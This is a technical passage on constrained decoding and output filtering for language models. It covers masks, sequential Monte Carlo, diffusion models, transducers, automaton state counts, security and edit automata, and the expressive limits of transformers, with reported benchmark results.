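Sequential Monte Carlo makes corrections as the evidence comes in. It writes several drafts, called particles, at the same time:

1. Extend each draft by one token, for example under a mask.
2. Give each draft a weight that corrects for the difference between the probabilities used in step 1 and the correct ones.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to the weights. Heavy drafts may appear several times, and light ones tend to disappear.

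With a mask, the weight at each step is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose we fill in the form with 100 drafts, and 90 start with *Yes* and 10 with *No*. At the next step the mask blocks 99% of the probability after *Yes* and none after *No*, so each *Yes* draft gets a weight of 0.01 and each *No* draft gets a weight of 1. The *Yes* drafts then have 0.9 of the total weight of 10.9, which is the correct share of 8.3%.

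This works less well with few drafts. With four, there is a 66% chance that all of them start with *Yes*, which leaves no draft starting with *No* to choose. With 16, the chance is still 19%. A good estimate of the future reduces this problem because it makes more drafts start with *No*.

Sequential Monte Carlo also suits graded preferences. We can let the model write without a mask and multiply a draft's weight by *e*^(−*λ*) at each violation. As the number of drafts increases, the results approach the correct probabilities without any estimate of *F*(*t*). But if most violations come late in the text, most changes to the weights do too, and the sampler may already have discarded the better openings.

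Dang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tokens for the drafts on Spider, a test in which a model translates questions into SQL. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states. They measured the slowdowns in a separate test on function calls.

| Method for choosing tokens | Slowdown | Correct with 1 draft | With 4 drafts | With 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
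| Ordinary mask | 1.08× | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask that avoids running out of tokens | 1.10× | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 3.11× | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Most of the gain comes from using more drafts. With eight drafts, the hidden Markov model is barely better than the mask that avoids running out of tokens, and it takes much more compute. It helped more on JSON function calls, where a model with 16,384 hidden states and four drafts got 70.5% right, compared with 69.7% for an ordinary mask with 16 drafts. But if we multiply the number of drafts by the slowdown, the four drafts take more compute than the 16.

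### Diffusion models

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest. It chooses the tokens within a step independently, so a left-to-right mask does not work. In an example from Dang and Ermon, both *1.* and *.1* are valid numbers, so a point may come first or second. If each position is equally likely to get a 1 or a point, a quarter of the results will be two points, which is not a number.

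The independence that causes this problem also allows an exact solution. In an ordinary model, choosing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens, whereas a diffusion model keeps the probabilities for the other positions fixed until the next step. Dang and Ermon can therefore work backwards through the positions and compute, for each state of the automaton, the total probability of all valid ways to fill in the rest, without needing a hidden Markov model. They then draw a complete valid text with exactly the right probabilities for that step.

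The result is exact only for each step. Dang and Ermon call sampling from the model's distribution over finished texts, restricted to valid ones, intractable. If the automaton is nondeterministic, even each step is approximate, because texts with several accepting paths again get too much weight.

Working through the positions one at a time made generation 114% slower. Dang and Ermon reduced the slowdown to 4% by first choosing the automaton's state at the middle of the text. The two halves are then independent, so the program can split each half again and process all the parts in parallel.

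The table shows some of their results for the diffusion model Dream-7B, both when it always takes the most likely tokens and when it samples at random.

| Task | Most likely tokens, unconstrained | Constrained | Random sampling, unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON (BFCL-Live) | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| The same calls in Python format | 22.4% | 69.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
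| Sudoku with a 4 × 4 grid | 36.4% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| SQL queries (Spider) | 52.7% | 53.0% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM-Symbolic) | 39.9% | 40.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

When decoding picks the most likely token at each step, the constraint helps greatly on tasks where the model often breaks the format, but hardly at all on SQL and mathematics. In another task, where the model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, the constraint raised accuracy from 53.6% to 100%. The automaton accepts only correct calculations that end with the target, so we can learn little about the model from that result.

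Dang and Ermon consider only hard constraints, but the same algorithm could handle graded preferences. If a deterministic automaton counts the violations, each violating transition can carry a factor of *e*^(−*λ*), and the backward calculation remains exact at each step.

### Passing a language model through a transducer

A mask excludes unwanted outputs, but a transducer can rewrite them. Suppose a form accepts *Yes* and *No*, and a transducer shortens every answer that begins with *Yes* to that word. If 90% of the model's answers begin with *Yes*, the system answers *Yes* 90% of the time. This preserves the model's tendency to agree but drops any conditions it attached.

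Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Transducing Language Models*, treat a language model combined with a transducer as a new language model. Its probability for an output is the sum of the original model's probabilities for all the texts that the transducer turns into that output. Sampling an output is easy, since we can generate text with the original model and then apply the transducer. Computing the probability of a given output is harder because very many texts may produce it. Even a transducer that only lowercases text turns 32 different strings into *hello*, and each of those strings can be split into tokens in several ways.

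To generate text with the new model, we need the probability that its output begins with a given prefix. For the transducer that converts text to lowercase, the probability of the prefix *ab* is the sum of the original model's probabilities for texts that begin with *AB*, *Ab*, *aB* or *ab*. Another transducer in the paper replaces *bad* with *ungood*. An output that begins with *ba* can then come from the complete text *ba*, or from a text that begins with *ba* and continues with any letter except *d*.

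Snæbjarnarson and colleagues give conditions under which such a sum has finitely many terms, and they also give an approximation that ignores unlikely texts. They tested the method on conversions from tokens to bytes, tokens to words, and DNA to amino acids, and found that the approximation gave good estimates with a fraction of the computation.

A transducer could also delete marked violations. The combined model would then never output them, and each shortened text would have the combined probability of the originals that reduce to it. Reweighting instead moves probability towards texts that already had fewer violations. Deletion is simpler when removing a passage doesn't damage the rest, but reweighting is better when the model would have to write a different answer.

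### Do masks make answers worse?

The evidence is mixed, partly because asking for a format can change an answer even without a mask. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the request from that of the mask across six models with public weights, three reasoning tests and four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without a mask.

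The six models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. One of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when a mask enforced any format other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics problems in XML fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect its training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

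*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses from masks, but only for some models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% when it wrote freely and 48.9% when a mask forced both its reasoning and its answer into JSON. Gemma 2 9B scored 82.7% when it wrote freely and 84.2% with the mask.

These comparisons can make masks look better than they are, because a correct answer counts as wrong if the grading program cannot find it in the text. Nguyen and colleagues also let each model reason freely and applied a mask only to a short final answer. Llama then scored 77.9% and Gemma 86.9%. The reasoning was the same as when the models wrote freely, so the improvement came entirely from extracting the answer. Masking the whole text instead gave scores 29 points lower for Llama and nearly 3 points lower for Gemma.

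Other work suggests that the damage depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a prompting technique that makes no difference to a strong model can badly hurt a weaker one. It also cites a study that found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues found errors in the prompts that Tam and colleagues used in an influential 2024 study reporting harm from format restrictions. Some of these prompts offered seven possible answers but told the model to choose one of four.

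A mask can considerably raise accuracy on function calls and similar outputs, where the format is a large part of the task, as it did for the diffusion models. For problems that require reasoning, it is safer to leave the reasoning free and constrain only the part that another program has to read. Lee and colleagues got a similar benefit by having the model answer freely first and then convert its answer. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and made two worse, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens.

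The constraint also has to start at the right moment. When Nguyen and colleagues switched on the mask at the first opening brace, the mask sometimes interrupted the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K was more than 30% lower than when they waited for the model to signal the end of its text.

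## Bounded length and added memory: when a limit of principle becomes a limit of size

The proofs that finite automata cannot compare two counts need strings of unlimited length. Every language model has a maximum output length, and every finite set of strings is regular, so an automaton exists for any set of outputs a model can produce. A programmer could also add a counter. The impossibility results therefore have no bearing on real systems for some rules, but for others the automaton would be too large to fit on any computer.

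### Counting states

Suppose an answer must have fewer violations than clean passages. An automaton can track the number of *b*'s minus the number of *a*'s. If no answer has more than *N* passages, this difference lies between −*N* and *N*, so 2*N* + 1 states are enough. For *N* = 100,000, that is 200,001 states, and a table with two four-byte entries per state takes 1.6 megabytes. About half as many states would do, because the remaining passages cannot reverse a lead of more than *N*/2.

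This assumes that another part of the system enforces the length limit. If the automaton also had to reject every longer text, it would need to track the length as well as the difference, which takes more than two billion states for *N* = 100,000.

Other impossibility results also become limits on size when text length is bounded by *N*. A transducer can make a text's spelling consistent by guessing at the start which spelling is in the majority, changing words that use the other spelling, and tracking the difference between the two counts to check its guess at the end. This takes about 4*N* states. A weighted automaton with a state for each position, or about *N* states, can add up the distances of all violations from the start of the text.

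Separate counts require more states because the states for each count multiply. To check that each of *m* separate counts stays at or below *k*, a single automaton needs (*k* + 1)*ᵐ* + 1 states. With a limit of 10 violations per rule, that is 161,052 states for five rules and about 26 billion for ten. A filter can avoid the multiplication by running a separate automaton for each rule, which for five rules takes five automata with 12 states each.

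Separate automata are not always enough for a token mask, because each may still have an acceptable ending when no single ending satisfies them all. This problem does not arise with upper limits on violations as long as the model can finish with clean passages, which leave every count unchanged.

A mask can also greatly increase the memory needed for each state. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) considers a simple design that stores the next state for every pair of state and token. For the Qwen3.5 models, which have a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, this table takes 77 megabytes for 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for 1,970. At the same rate, 200,001 states would take about 149 gigabytes. Asadulaev's own system instead recomputes the entries for the current state at every step, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds. It needs only 512 bytes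 per state, or about 102 megabytes for 200,001 states.

### Forbidding repetition

Some simple rules need far more states than any computer could store. Suppose we divide a text written with only two letters into passages of *n* symbols and forbid any passage from occurring twice. After the first passage, the automaton needs a different state for each of the 2*ⁿ* passages it could have read, because each rules out a different second passage. For *n* = 100 this is more than 10³⁰ states, although a text of 200 symbols is long enough to break the rule.

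Longer texts make the number grow even faster. The automaton has to track which of the 2*ⁿ* possible passages have already occurred, and there are 2 to the power 2*ⁿ* possible sets of these passages. If *n* is 5, there are 32 possible passages and about 4.3 billion sets. Texts of up to 165 symbols are enough to make the automaton distinguish all these sets.

By contrast, an automaton that forbids one known passage of *n* symbols needs only *n* + 1 states, because it just has to track how much of the passage the latest symbols match. A passage of 100 symbols requires 101 states.

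An ordinary program can easily enforce both rules. To prevent repetition, it stores the passages it has seen and looks up each new one. Storing a passage of 100 symbols from a two-letter alphabet takes 100 bits, but those bits can take 2¹⁰⁰ different values, and a finite automaton needs a state for each. The difference between two counts of up to 100,000 fits into 18 bits, so an automaton can track it with a few hundred thousand states. Every computer is technically a finite automaton because its memory is finite, but its table of states would be too large to write out.

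Most sets of fixed-length strings need very large automata, as the rule against repetition does. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ sets of 100-symbol strings over a two-letter alphabet, but far fewer automata with up to 10²⁷ states, so most of these sets need a larger automaton. *The number of languages with maximum state complexity* (2019) gives the exact maximum number of states that a set of strings of a fixed length can need, and proves that some set reaches this maximum at every length.

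### Counters that wait until the end

A Parikh automaton is a finite automaton with counters. Each transition adds fixed amounts to the counters, but the automaton cannot check them until the input ends. It accepts if it ends in a final state and the counter totals satisfy a fixed condition, which may combine linear inequalities and divisibility tests. Klaedtke and Rueß introduced these automata, and *On the expressiveness of Parikh automata and related models* (Cadilhac, Finkel and McKenzie, 2011) examines what they can express.

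A Parikh automaton with one state and two counters can check that at most half of the passages in a text of any length are violations. One counter counts the violations, *x*, the other counts the clean passages, *y*, and the automaton requires *x* ≤ *y*. To require at least ten clean passages per violation, it uses the condition 10*x* ≤ *y* instead.

Guha, Jecker and colleagues note in *Parikh Automata over Infinite Words* (2022) that testing the counters only at the end preserves many of the useful algorithmic properties of finite automata. Halting is undecidable for two-counter machines because they can test their counters at any time. Guha and colleagues found a similar boundary for texts that never end. An algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts at least one text if the condition on the counters has to hold only once or infinitely often, but no algorithm can decide this for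 all such automata if the condition has to hold at every step.

For finite texts, the guarantees depend on how the automaton makes choices. The table combines results from Cadilhac and colleagues with those from *History-deterministic Parikh Automata* (2022). An automaton is history-deterministic if it can always make its choices correctly based on what it has already read.

| Question | Deterministic | History-deterministic | Nondeterministic |
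|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept any text? | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does it accept every text? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Does it accept every text that another automaton of the same kind accepts? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A designer who keeps the automaton deterministic can therefore still check whether two versions of a rule agree on all texts.

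Masks become harder to compute, because for each token we have to ask whether any acceptable ending remains. This is the first question in the table, with the counters already partly filled. It is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it in polynomial time for every Parikh automaton. For a simple rule, we can work out the mask by hand. Suppose an answer may have up to 20 passages, at most half of them violations, and the model has written 10 violations and 3 clean passages. The mask must now forbid another violation, because even six clean passages after it would leave 11 violations and only 9 clean passages. Without a length limit, enough clean passages could always follow, so the mask would never forbid a violation and would only prevent the answer from ending while violations outnumber clean passages.

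Counters do not enable an automaton to check for exact repetition. Cadilhac and colleagues prove that no Parikh automaton accepts exactly the strings *w*#*w*, in which the same passage, of any length, appears on both sides of a marker. A nondeterministic Parikh automaton can accept the strings in which the two passages differ, by guessing a position where they differ and counting up to it in both. A deterministic one cannot, because it can distinguish only polynomially many prefixes of each length and would need to distinguish all 2*ⁿ* passages of length *n*.

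### Registers for penalties that may change later

Graded preferences require scores, and later text may change the penalty for an earlier passage. *Regular Functions, Cost Register Automata, and Generalized Min-Cost Problems* (Alur, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an event with a penalty of 5 points, or only 4 if a certain other event follows at any later time. We could penalize factual claims this way, with the lower penalty for claims that are followed at some point by a source.

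A deterministic weighted automaton cannot compute this score. A source that arrives after *n* claims must lower the total by *n* points, but the automaton's transition weights are bounded. A cost register automaton can compute the score with two registers. In the simplest version of these machines, each step sets every register to a constant or to some register's old value plus a constant, and the machine never tests the values. Register *x* holds the correct total so far, and register *y* holds the total if a source is still to come.

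| Passage | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5 | 4 |
| Claim | 10 | 8 |
| Source | 8 | 8 |
| Claim | 13 | 12 |

At each claim, the machine adds 5 to *x* and 4 to *y*. At a source, it copies *y* into *x*. The score is the final value of *x*.

Alur and colleagues prove that polynomial-time algorithms can find the lowest score that one of these machines gives any text, decide whether two machines always give the same score, and decide whether one machine's score ever exceeds the other's. A deterministic machine that can also take the smaller of two register values can compute the minimum number of spelling changes. But machines with this operation can compute every score that a nondeterministic min-plus automaton can, so by Krob's theorem no algorithm can always decide whether two of them always give the same score.

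The number of registers needed also matters. *Decision Problems for Additive Regular Functions* (Alur and Raghothaman, 2013) shows that it depends on how many registers can hold values that grow arbitrarily far apart. In the example, the values of *x* and *y* move another point apart with every claim until a source appears, so one register would not be enough. The paper also covers games in which one player tries to reach a target at the lowest cost. An algorithm can solve these games if no cost is negative, but no algorithm can solve them in general if costs can be negative.

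### A stack for nested formats

In nested formats such as JSON, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket. If there were only one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of 64, a finite automaton could track the depth with 65 states and one more for errors. JSON has two kinds, braces and square brackets, and the automaton has to record the kind of every open bracket. It therefore needs a separate state for each possible sequence of up to 64 open brackets, which makes 2⁶⁵ − 1 states, or about 37 billion billion. A stack can hold any one of these sequences in at most 64 entries.

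An automaton with a stack can check that the second half of a string of any length is the first half in reverse, which a Parikh automaton, with counters instead of a stack, cannot. A Parikh automaton can check that three letters occur equally often, which an automaton with a single stack cannot. Neither can recognize an exact repetition.

We can combine a stack with any finite automaton, so a format with nested brackets can also have a cap on violations. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they have a string in common, so a designer who combines two nested formats has no general way to check whether any output satisfies both.

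Masks also take more computation with a stack, because whether a token is allowed may depend on the stack's contents. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report that some earlier methods needed more than half an hour to prepare a grammar, and others more than a second per token to compute the mask. Their tool identifies in advance the cases that do not depend on the stack. It prepares grammars about 18 times faster on average than an existing tool, then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Asadulaev limits the stack to 64 entries and proves that, for the recursive schemas in that system, a table based on the top two entries is enough.

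### Constraints on what a program means

A grammar can require a program's brackets to match, but it cannot require the program to use only variables that exist. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets a user write constraints on a program's structure. It represents all the programs that could still result from an unfinished text, removes those that break the constraints, and checks whether any remain.

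In one example, a model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After *1+2*, the tool blocks another plus sign, because that would complete the even number 2. It allows another digit, because the model could still write *1+221*.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a partial program can still be completed into an acceptable one, even for constraints that are easy to check on a finished program. When the tool checks types in the programming language TypeScript, it therefore rules out only some of the unacceptable programs. It never rules out a correctly typed program within the part of the language it covers, but it may let the model continue a text that cannot be completed into one. A check of the finished program catches any remaining errors.

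Nagy and colleagues tested CodeLlama-13B on 72 TypeScript tasks at five randomness settings, for a total of 360 attempts. Without constraints, the model wrote 259 programs that compiled, compared with 236 with a grammar alone and 319 with the type constraints. The grammar alone did worse than no constraint probably because it covers only part of TypeScript. A specialized tool by Mündler and colleagues, which covers more of the language, reached 347. A program that compiles may still not do what the task asks.

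The type constraints added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token, while the model alone took 81. In some attempts they took effect too late to help. For example, without the constraints, the model declared a value as constant and later tried to change it. The constraints would forbid the change but not the earlier declaration, and the model typically cannot recover from such a conflict. At best, it fills the program with useless but permitted text, such as comments.

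In *AGDECODE*, Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) address errors that depend on the values of variables. A C program containing `16 / num` is safe only if `num` cannot be zero at that point, which may depend on every earlier condition. Their tool turns the question into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which may not find an answer in time.

When Maghera and colleagues tested the tool with CodeLlama-13B, between 22% and 25% of queries reached the five-second time limit. The solver typically took between one and two seconds to confirm that a safe ending remained. The tool can treat a timeout as a rejection, which may block safe programs, or let the model continue and check again later. They used the second option, so parts of a program could remain unverified for a while.

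### Which limits remain in practice

The table shows how several earlier impossibility results change when a text has at most *N* passages, and what a program needs if it doesn't have to be an automaton.

| Task | States for a finite-state machine | Memory for an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if violations are in the minority | At most 2*N* + 1 | Two counters |
| Make the spelling follow the majority | About 4*N* | Two counters and a second pass over the text |
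| Add up the distances of violations from the start | About *N*, with weights up to *N* | A position and a total |
| Prefer an output with fewer violations of each of two rules | At most (2*N* + 1)², reading both outputs in step | Four counters |
| Forbid repeated passages of *n* symbols | At least 2*ⁿ* | The earlier passages |

The objection largely succeeds for a filter that reads finished text. A programmer who wants to compare two counts should use two counters, and the proof that no finite automaton can compare them is no reason to drop the rule. Even the rule against repetition is a problem only if the filter must be a finite automaton.

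The objection is weaker when a designer wants to combine rules into one machine. Comparing outputs on two rules takes up to about 4 million states for texts of 1,000 passages and up to about 40 billion for texts of 100,000. Eisner proved that finding the best output is hard when the constraints are part of the input, and the proof still holds when length is limited.

Questions about all possible texts also remain hard. With a length limit, an algorithm can decide whether two min-plus automata always give the same score by trying every text, but there are more than 10³⁰ two-letter strings of 100 symbols. Extra memory makes such questions harder because it allows more complicated rules. A designer who needs to prove that a new version of a rule agrees with the old one therefore has a reason to express the rule as a deterministic automaton, or as one of the deterministic counter or register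 machines for which the question is decidable.

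## Output filters: automata and neural classifiers compared

An output filter passes, blocks or edits what a model has written. It may be a finite automaton, an ordinary program, or a neural classifier, which is a trained network that scores text. These can compute very different things, but some limits apply to all of them because those limits depend on the input the filter receives.

### One reply or several

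A filter that receives only a reply with two unrequested personal details cannot determine whether that reply is the best available, because the answer depends on what else the model could have written. More memory or a better classifier would not help.

A filter that sees one reply can therefore only apply a threshold, whether to a violation count or to a classifier's score. Choosing the reply that violates the rules least requires several candidates and a ranker, a program that compares them. Ranking takes more computation. If 90% of replies pass the threshold, a system that blocks the rest and retries generates about 1.1 replies per answer, while a ranker with twenty candidates always needs twenty. The user also has to wait until all the candidates are finished.

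The threshold works badly for prompts where every reply has violations, because the system keeps trying and then returns nothing. A simple compromise is to store the best blocked reply and return it if all attempts fail. The system then acts as a filter unless every attempt is blocked, in which case it ranks the replies.

A ranker can also make a classifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose one of twenty replies is harmful, but the classifier gives it the best score. A ranker will return that reply every time, whereas a filter that receives one of the twenty at random will get the harmful one only 5% of the time.

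Computer security has a general form of the distinction. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule. Schneider calls a rule a property if we can judge each run by itself. A monitor sees only one run, so it can enforce only properties. His example of a rule that is not a property is a ban on information flowing from one variable to another, because whether a value reveals a secret depends on what the value would have been if the secret had been different.

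A similar rule for a chatbot might be that the price it quotes for insurance must not depend on the customer's name. Any single price may look reasonable, so an auditor has to compare the replies to prompts that differ only in the name to find a violation. "Return the least-violating reply available" is not a property either, because checking it also requires comparing replies.

### Stopping a text while it streams

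Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing it, so a filter may have to decide about each passage before it sees the next. Schneider shows that a rule must meet two more conditions for a monitor to enforce it in this situation:

- If a text breaks the rule, every continuation of it breaks the rule too. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a bad beginning through in the hope of a good ending, and the text might stop before the good ending came.
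- If an endless run breaks the rule, it has already done so after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which informally means they require that some bad thing never happens. The table shows how this idea applies to text.

| Rule | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most two personal details | Yes | Nothing that follows can undo a third. |
| No two violations in a row | Yes | Nothing that follows can separate them. |
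| No claim goes more than ten passages without a source | Yes | After the eleventh passage it is too late. |
| Every claim has a source somewhere after it | No | A source may still come. |
| At most half of the passages are violations | No | *a* breaks the rule, but *ab* satisfies it. |

If a rule is not a safety property, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that is. For the last rule in the table, it could require that at every point in the text, at most half of the passages so far are violations. This blocks *abb* at its first passage, although only one of its three passages is a violation. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always guarantees the original one, and that the strictest rule forbids everything.

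Rules about meaning often have the same difficulty. An answer may state a common medical myth and then explain why it is false. A filter that stops at the myth blocks a helpful answer, but one that waits for the correction may display the myth alone if the model never writes the correction.

Schneider represents safety properties by security automata. These are like ordinary automata, except that they may have infinitely many states and they reject as soon as no transition is available. One example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. It needs two states, one for before the first read and one for after. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send a message after reading a file.

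The stricter version of the rule about half the passages is also a safety property, but its automaton needs infinitely many states. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values. He doesn't consider this a serious restriction, because the security rules that real systems enforce need little storage.

Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties for a different reason. A monitor can stop a program, but it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule is that no user waits more than two seconds for the next word, stopping the model does not prevent the violation.

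Monitors are easy to combine. Several running together enforce all their rules, because each can stop the text whenever its own rule requires it. Token masks are not always this easy to combine.

### Holding text back and changing it

Stopping a text is a crude remedy, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor that can do progressively more.

| Monitor | What it can do | Example for text |
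|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the text | End the reply before a password |
| Suppression automaton | Stop the text or leave items out | Drop a sentence with a telephone number |
| Insertion automaton | Stop the text or add items | Put a warning before medical advice |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Hold a passage back and display it later |

Two standards for judging monitors are soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any output that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, because a filter that replaces every answer with the same refusal is sound for any rule that the refusal satisfies.

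The strictest form of transparency requires a monitor to pass every acceptable text unchanged and without delay. If the monitored program can produce any sequence of actions, all these monitors then enforce exactly the safety properties, whether or not they can edit. For example, under the rule that at most half of the passages may be violations, the monitor has to display a violation *a* as soon as it arrives, since a compliant passage *b* may follow and make the text acceptable. But it also has to withhold *a*, since the text may end there. Dropping *a* or inserting another passage before it does not help, because the acceptable text *ab* would be changed.

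One solution is to limit the possible continuations. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of programs that must close all open resources before they exit. If another tool has already added the closing steps at every exit, the monitor can let a program open a resource, because the program will close it before exiting. Similarly, if a system adds a warning to the end of every medical answer, a filter can display the advice before the warning appears.

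Another way is to accept a different text that means the same. In one of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket either before or after boarding, and may board only once. Showing the ticket twice is harmless, so if a passenger is about to board without having shown one, an insertion automaton can add that step first. A suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule. If it lets the passenger board, the passenger might never show a ticket, and if it blocks boarding, it changes the journey of someone who would have shown one afterward.

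Their log-in example has the opposite result. An unauthenticated log-in followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone, but two authenticated log-ins differ from one. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated log-in and wait, but an insertion automaton can't add an authenticated log-in because the user may be about to provide one. So neither kind of monitor can replace the other.

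If a delay is acceptable, an edit automaton can also enforce the rule about half the passages. It withholds passages while violations are in the majority and inserts them once enough clean passages have followed. The table shows how this works on *abbaab*.

| New passage | Violations so far | Displayed now | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 of 1 | Nothing | *a* |
| *b* | 1 of 2 | *ab* | Nothing |
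| *b* | 1 of 3 | *b* | Nothing |
| *a* | 2 of 4 | *a* | Nothing |
| *a* | 3 of 5 | Nothing | *a* |
| *b* | 3 of 6 | *ab* | Nothing |

If the text ends while the automaton is holding back output, the reader has received the longest beginning of the text that satisfies the rule. Holding back output can make the reader wait. An answer with ten violations followed by ten clean passages appears all at once at the end, as it would with a filter that reads only finished text.

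Editing also has practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to produce what it needs to insert, such as a password. A text filter can insert a standard warning but not the missing source for a claim.

### What a transformer can compute

Neural text classifiers are commonly transformers, the kind of network that language models also use. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of the lists at other positions.

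If the network writes 1 for each violation and −1 for each clean passage, the plain average over the text is positive exactly when violations are in the majority. A single layer can make this comparison for texts of any length if the arithmetic is exact, but no finite automaton can. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) reports that transformers can in theory also check whether the number of *a*'s is at least the square, or any other fixed power, of the number of *b*'s.

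Automata have a different advantage, which is that they take one step per symbol and so take more steps on a longer text. A transformer processes all positions at once, with the same number of layers however long the text is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that transformers whose numbers gain digits only slowly as the text gets longer can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to numbers far more precise than any practical system uses.

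At least one regular language is probably outside TC⁰. In this language, each symbol stands for one way of rearranging five cups in a row, and the language contains the strings that return every cup to its original place. An automaton needs only 120 states, one for each order of the cups. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), this language is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognize the language at all lengths. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller, so Lin and Barcelo say it is unknown whether TC⁰ contains every regular language.

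A few more layers would be enough, because we can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 symbols and 20 for about a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can recognize every regular language if its depth grows logarithmically with the length of the text, and that it can reach this depth by repeating the same layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives another construction with logarithmic depth. It also cites experiments suggesting that training a transformer to simulate certain automata may require such growth.

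The limit also disappears if the transformer writes out intermediate steps before answering. Lin and Barcelo note that such transformers can in principle carry out any computation. A classifier that writes its reasoning before giving a verdict could follow the cups one rearrangement at a time, but this would take at least as many steps as the automaton takes.

### The effect of rounding

Real networks round their numbers, and the theory gives very different answers depending on where the rounding happens.

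*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language that can count the earlier positions at which a condition holds, add such counts and compare them. The paper also showed how to turn any C-RASP program into a standard transformer. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that C-RASP has exactly the same expressive power as transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention.

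C-RASP can express the streaming rule that violations must not be in the majority at any point in the text. The program counts the positions where the *a*'s (violations) so far outnumber the *b*'s and requires that count to be zero. This nests one count inside another, which corresponds to two layers.

If a transformer rounds inside attention too, it becomes much weaker. When attention averages evenly over a long text, each position's weight is so small that it rounds to zero. Li and Cotterell (2025) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that these transformers recognize exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left.

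The automaton that allows at most two violations has this property because it only moves forward through 0, 1, 2 and Over, but the automaton that forbids two violations in a row lacks it because it returns from Warned to Clear after every isolated violation. A transformer of this kind can therefore enforce the cap at every length, but not the ban on consecutive violations. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes these networks as able to count only up to a threshold. Capped constraints in finite-state Optimality Theory count the same way.

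| Rule | Finite automaton | Transformer that rounds everywhere | Transformer with exact sums in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two violations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even number of violations | Yes | No | No |
| More clean passages than violations | No | No | Yes |

The table is for transformers without position encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's position. Adding them can change the results. For example, according to Lin and Barcelo, a transformer with position encodings can recognize the strings with an even number of *a*'s.

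### What networks learn

Even if some setting of a network's weights would enforce a rule, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues tested this with strings made of a fixed number of blocks, where each block repeats one letter and the letters alternate. For example, *aabbba* has three blocks. Their theory predicts that a transformer with *k* layers can recognize strings with *k* + 2 blocks but not *k* + 3.

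| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 11% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62% |

The predictions are close for small numbers of blocks. For twelve blocks, ten layers should be enough, but the trained network reached only 62% accuracy. A finite automaton for the same task has 14 states and needs no training, because a programmer can write it down directly.

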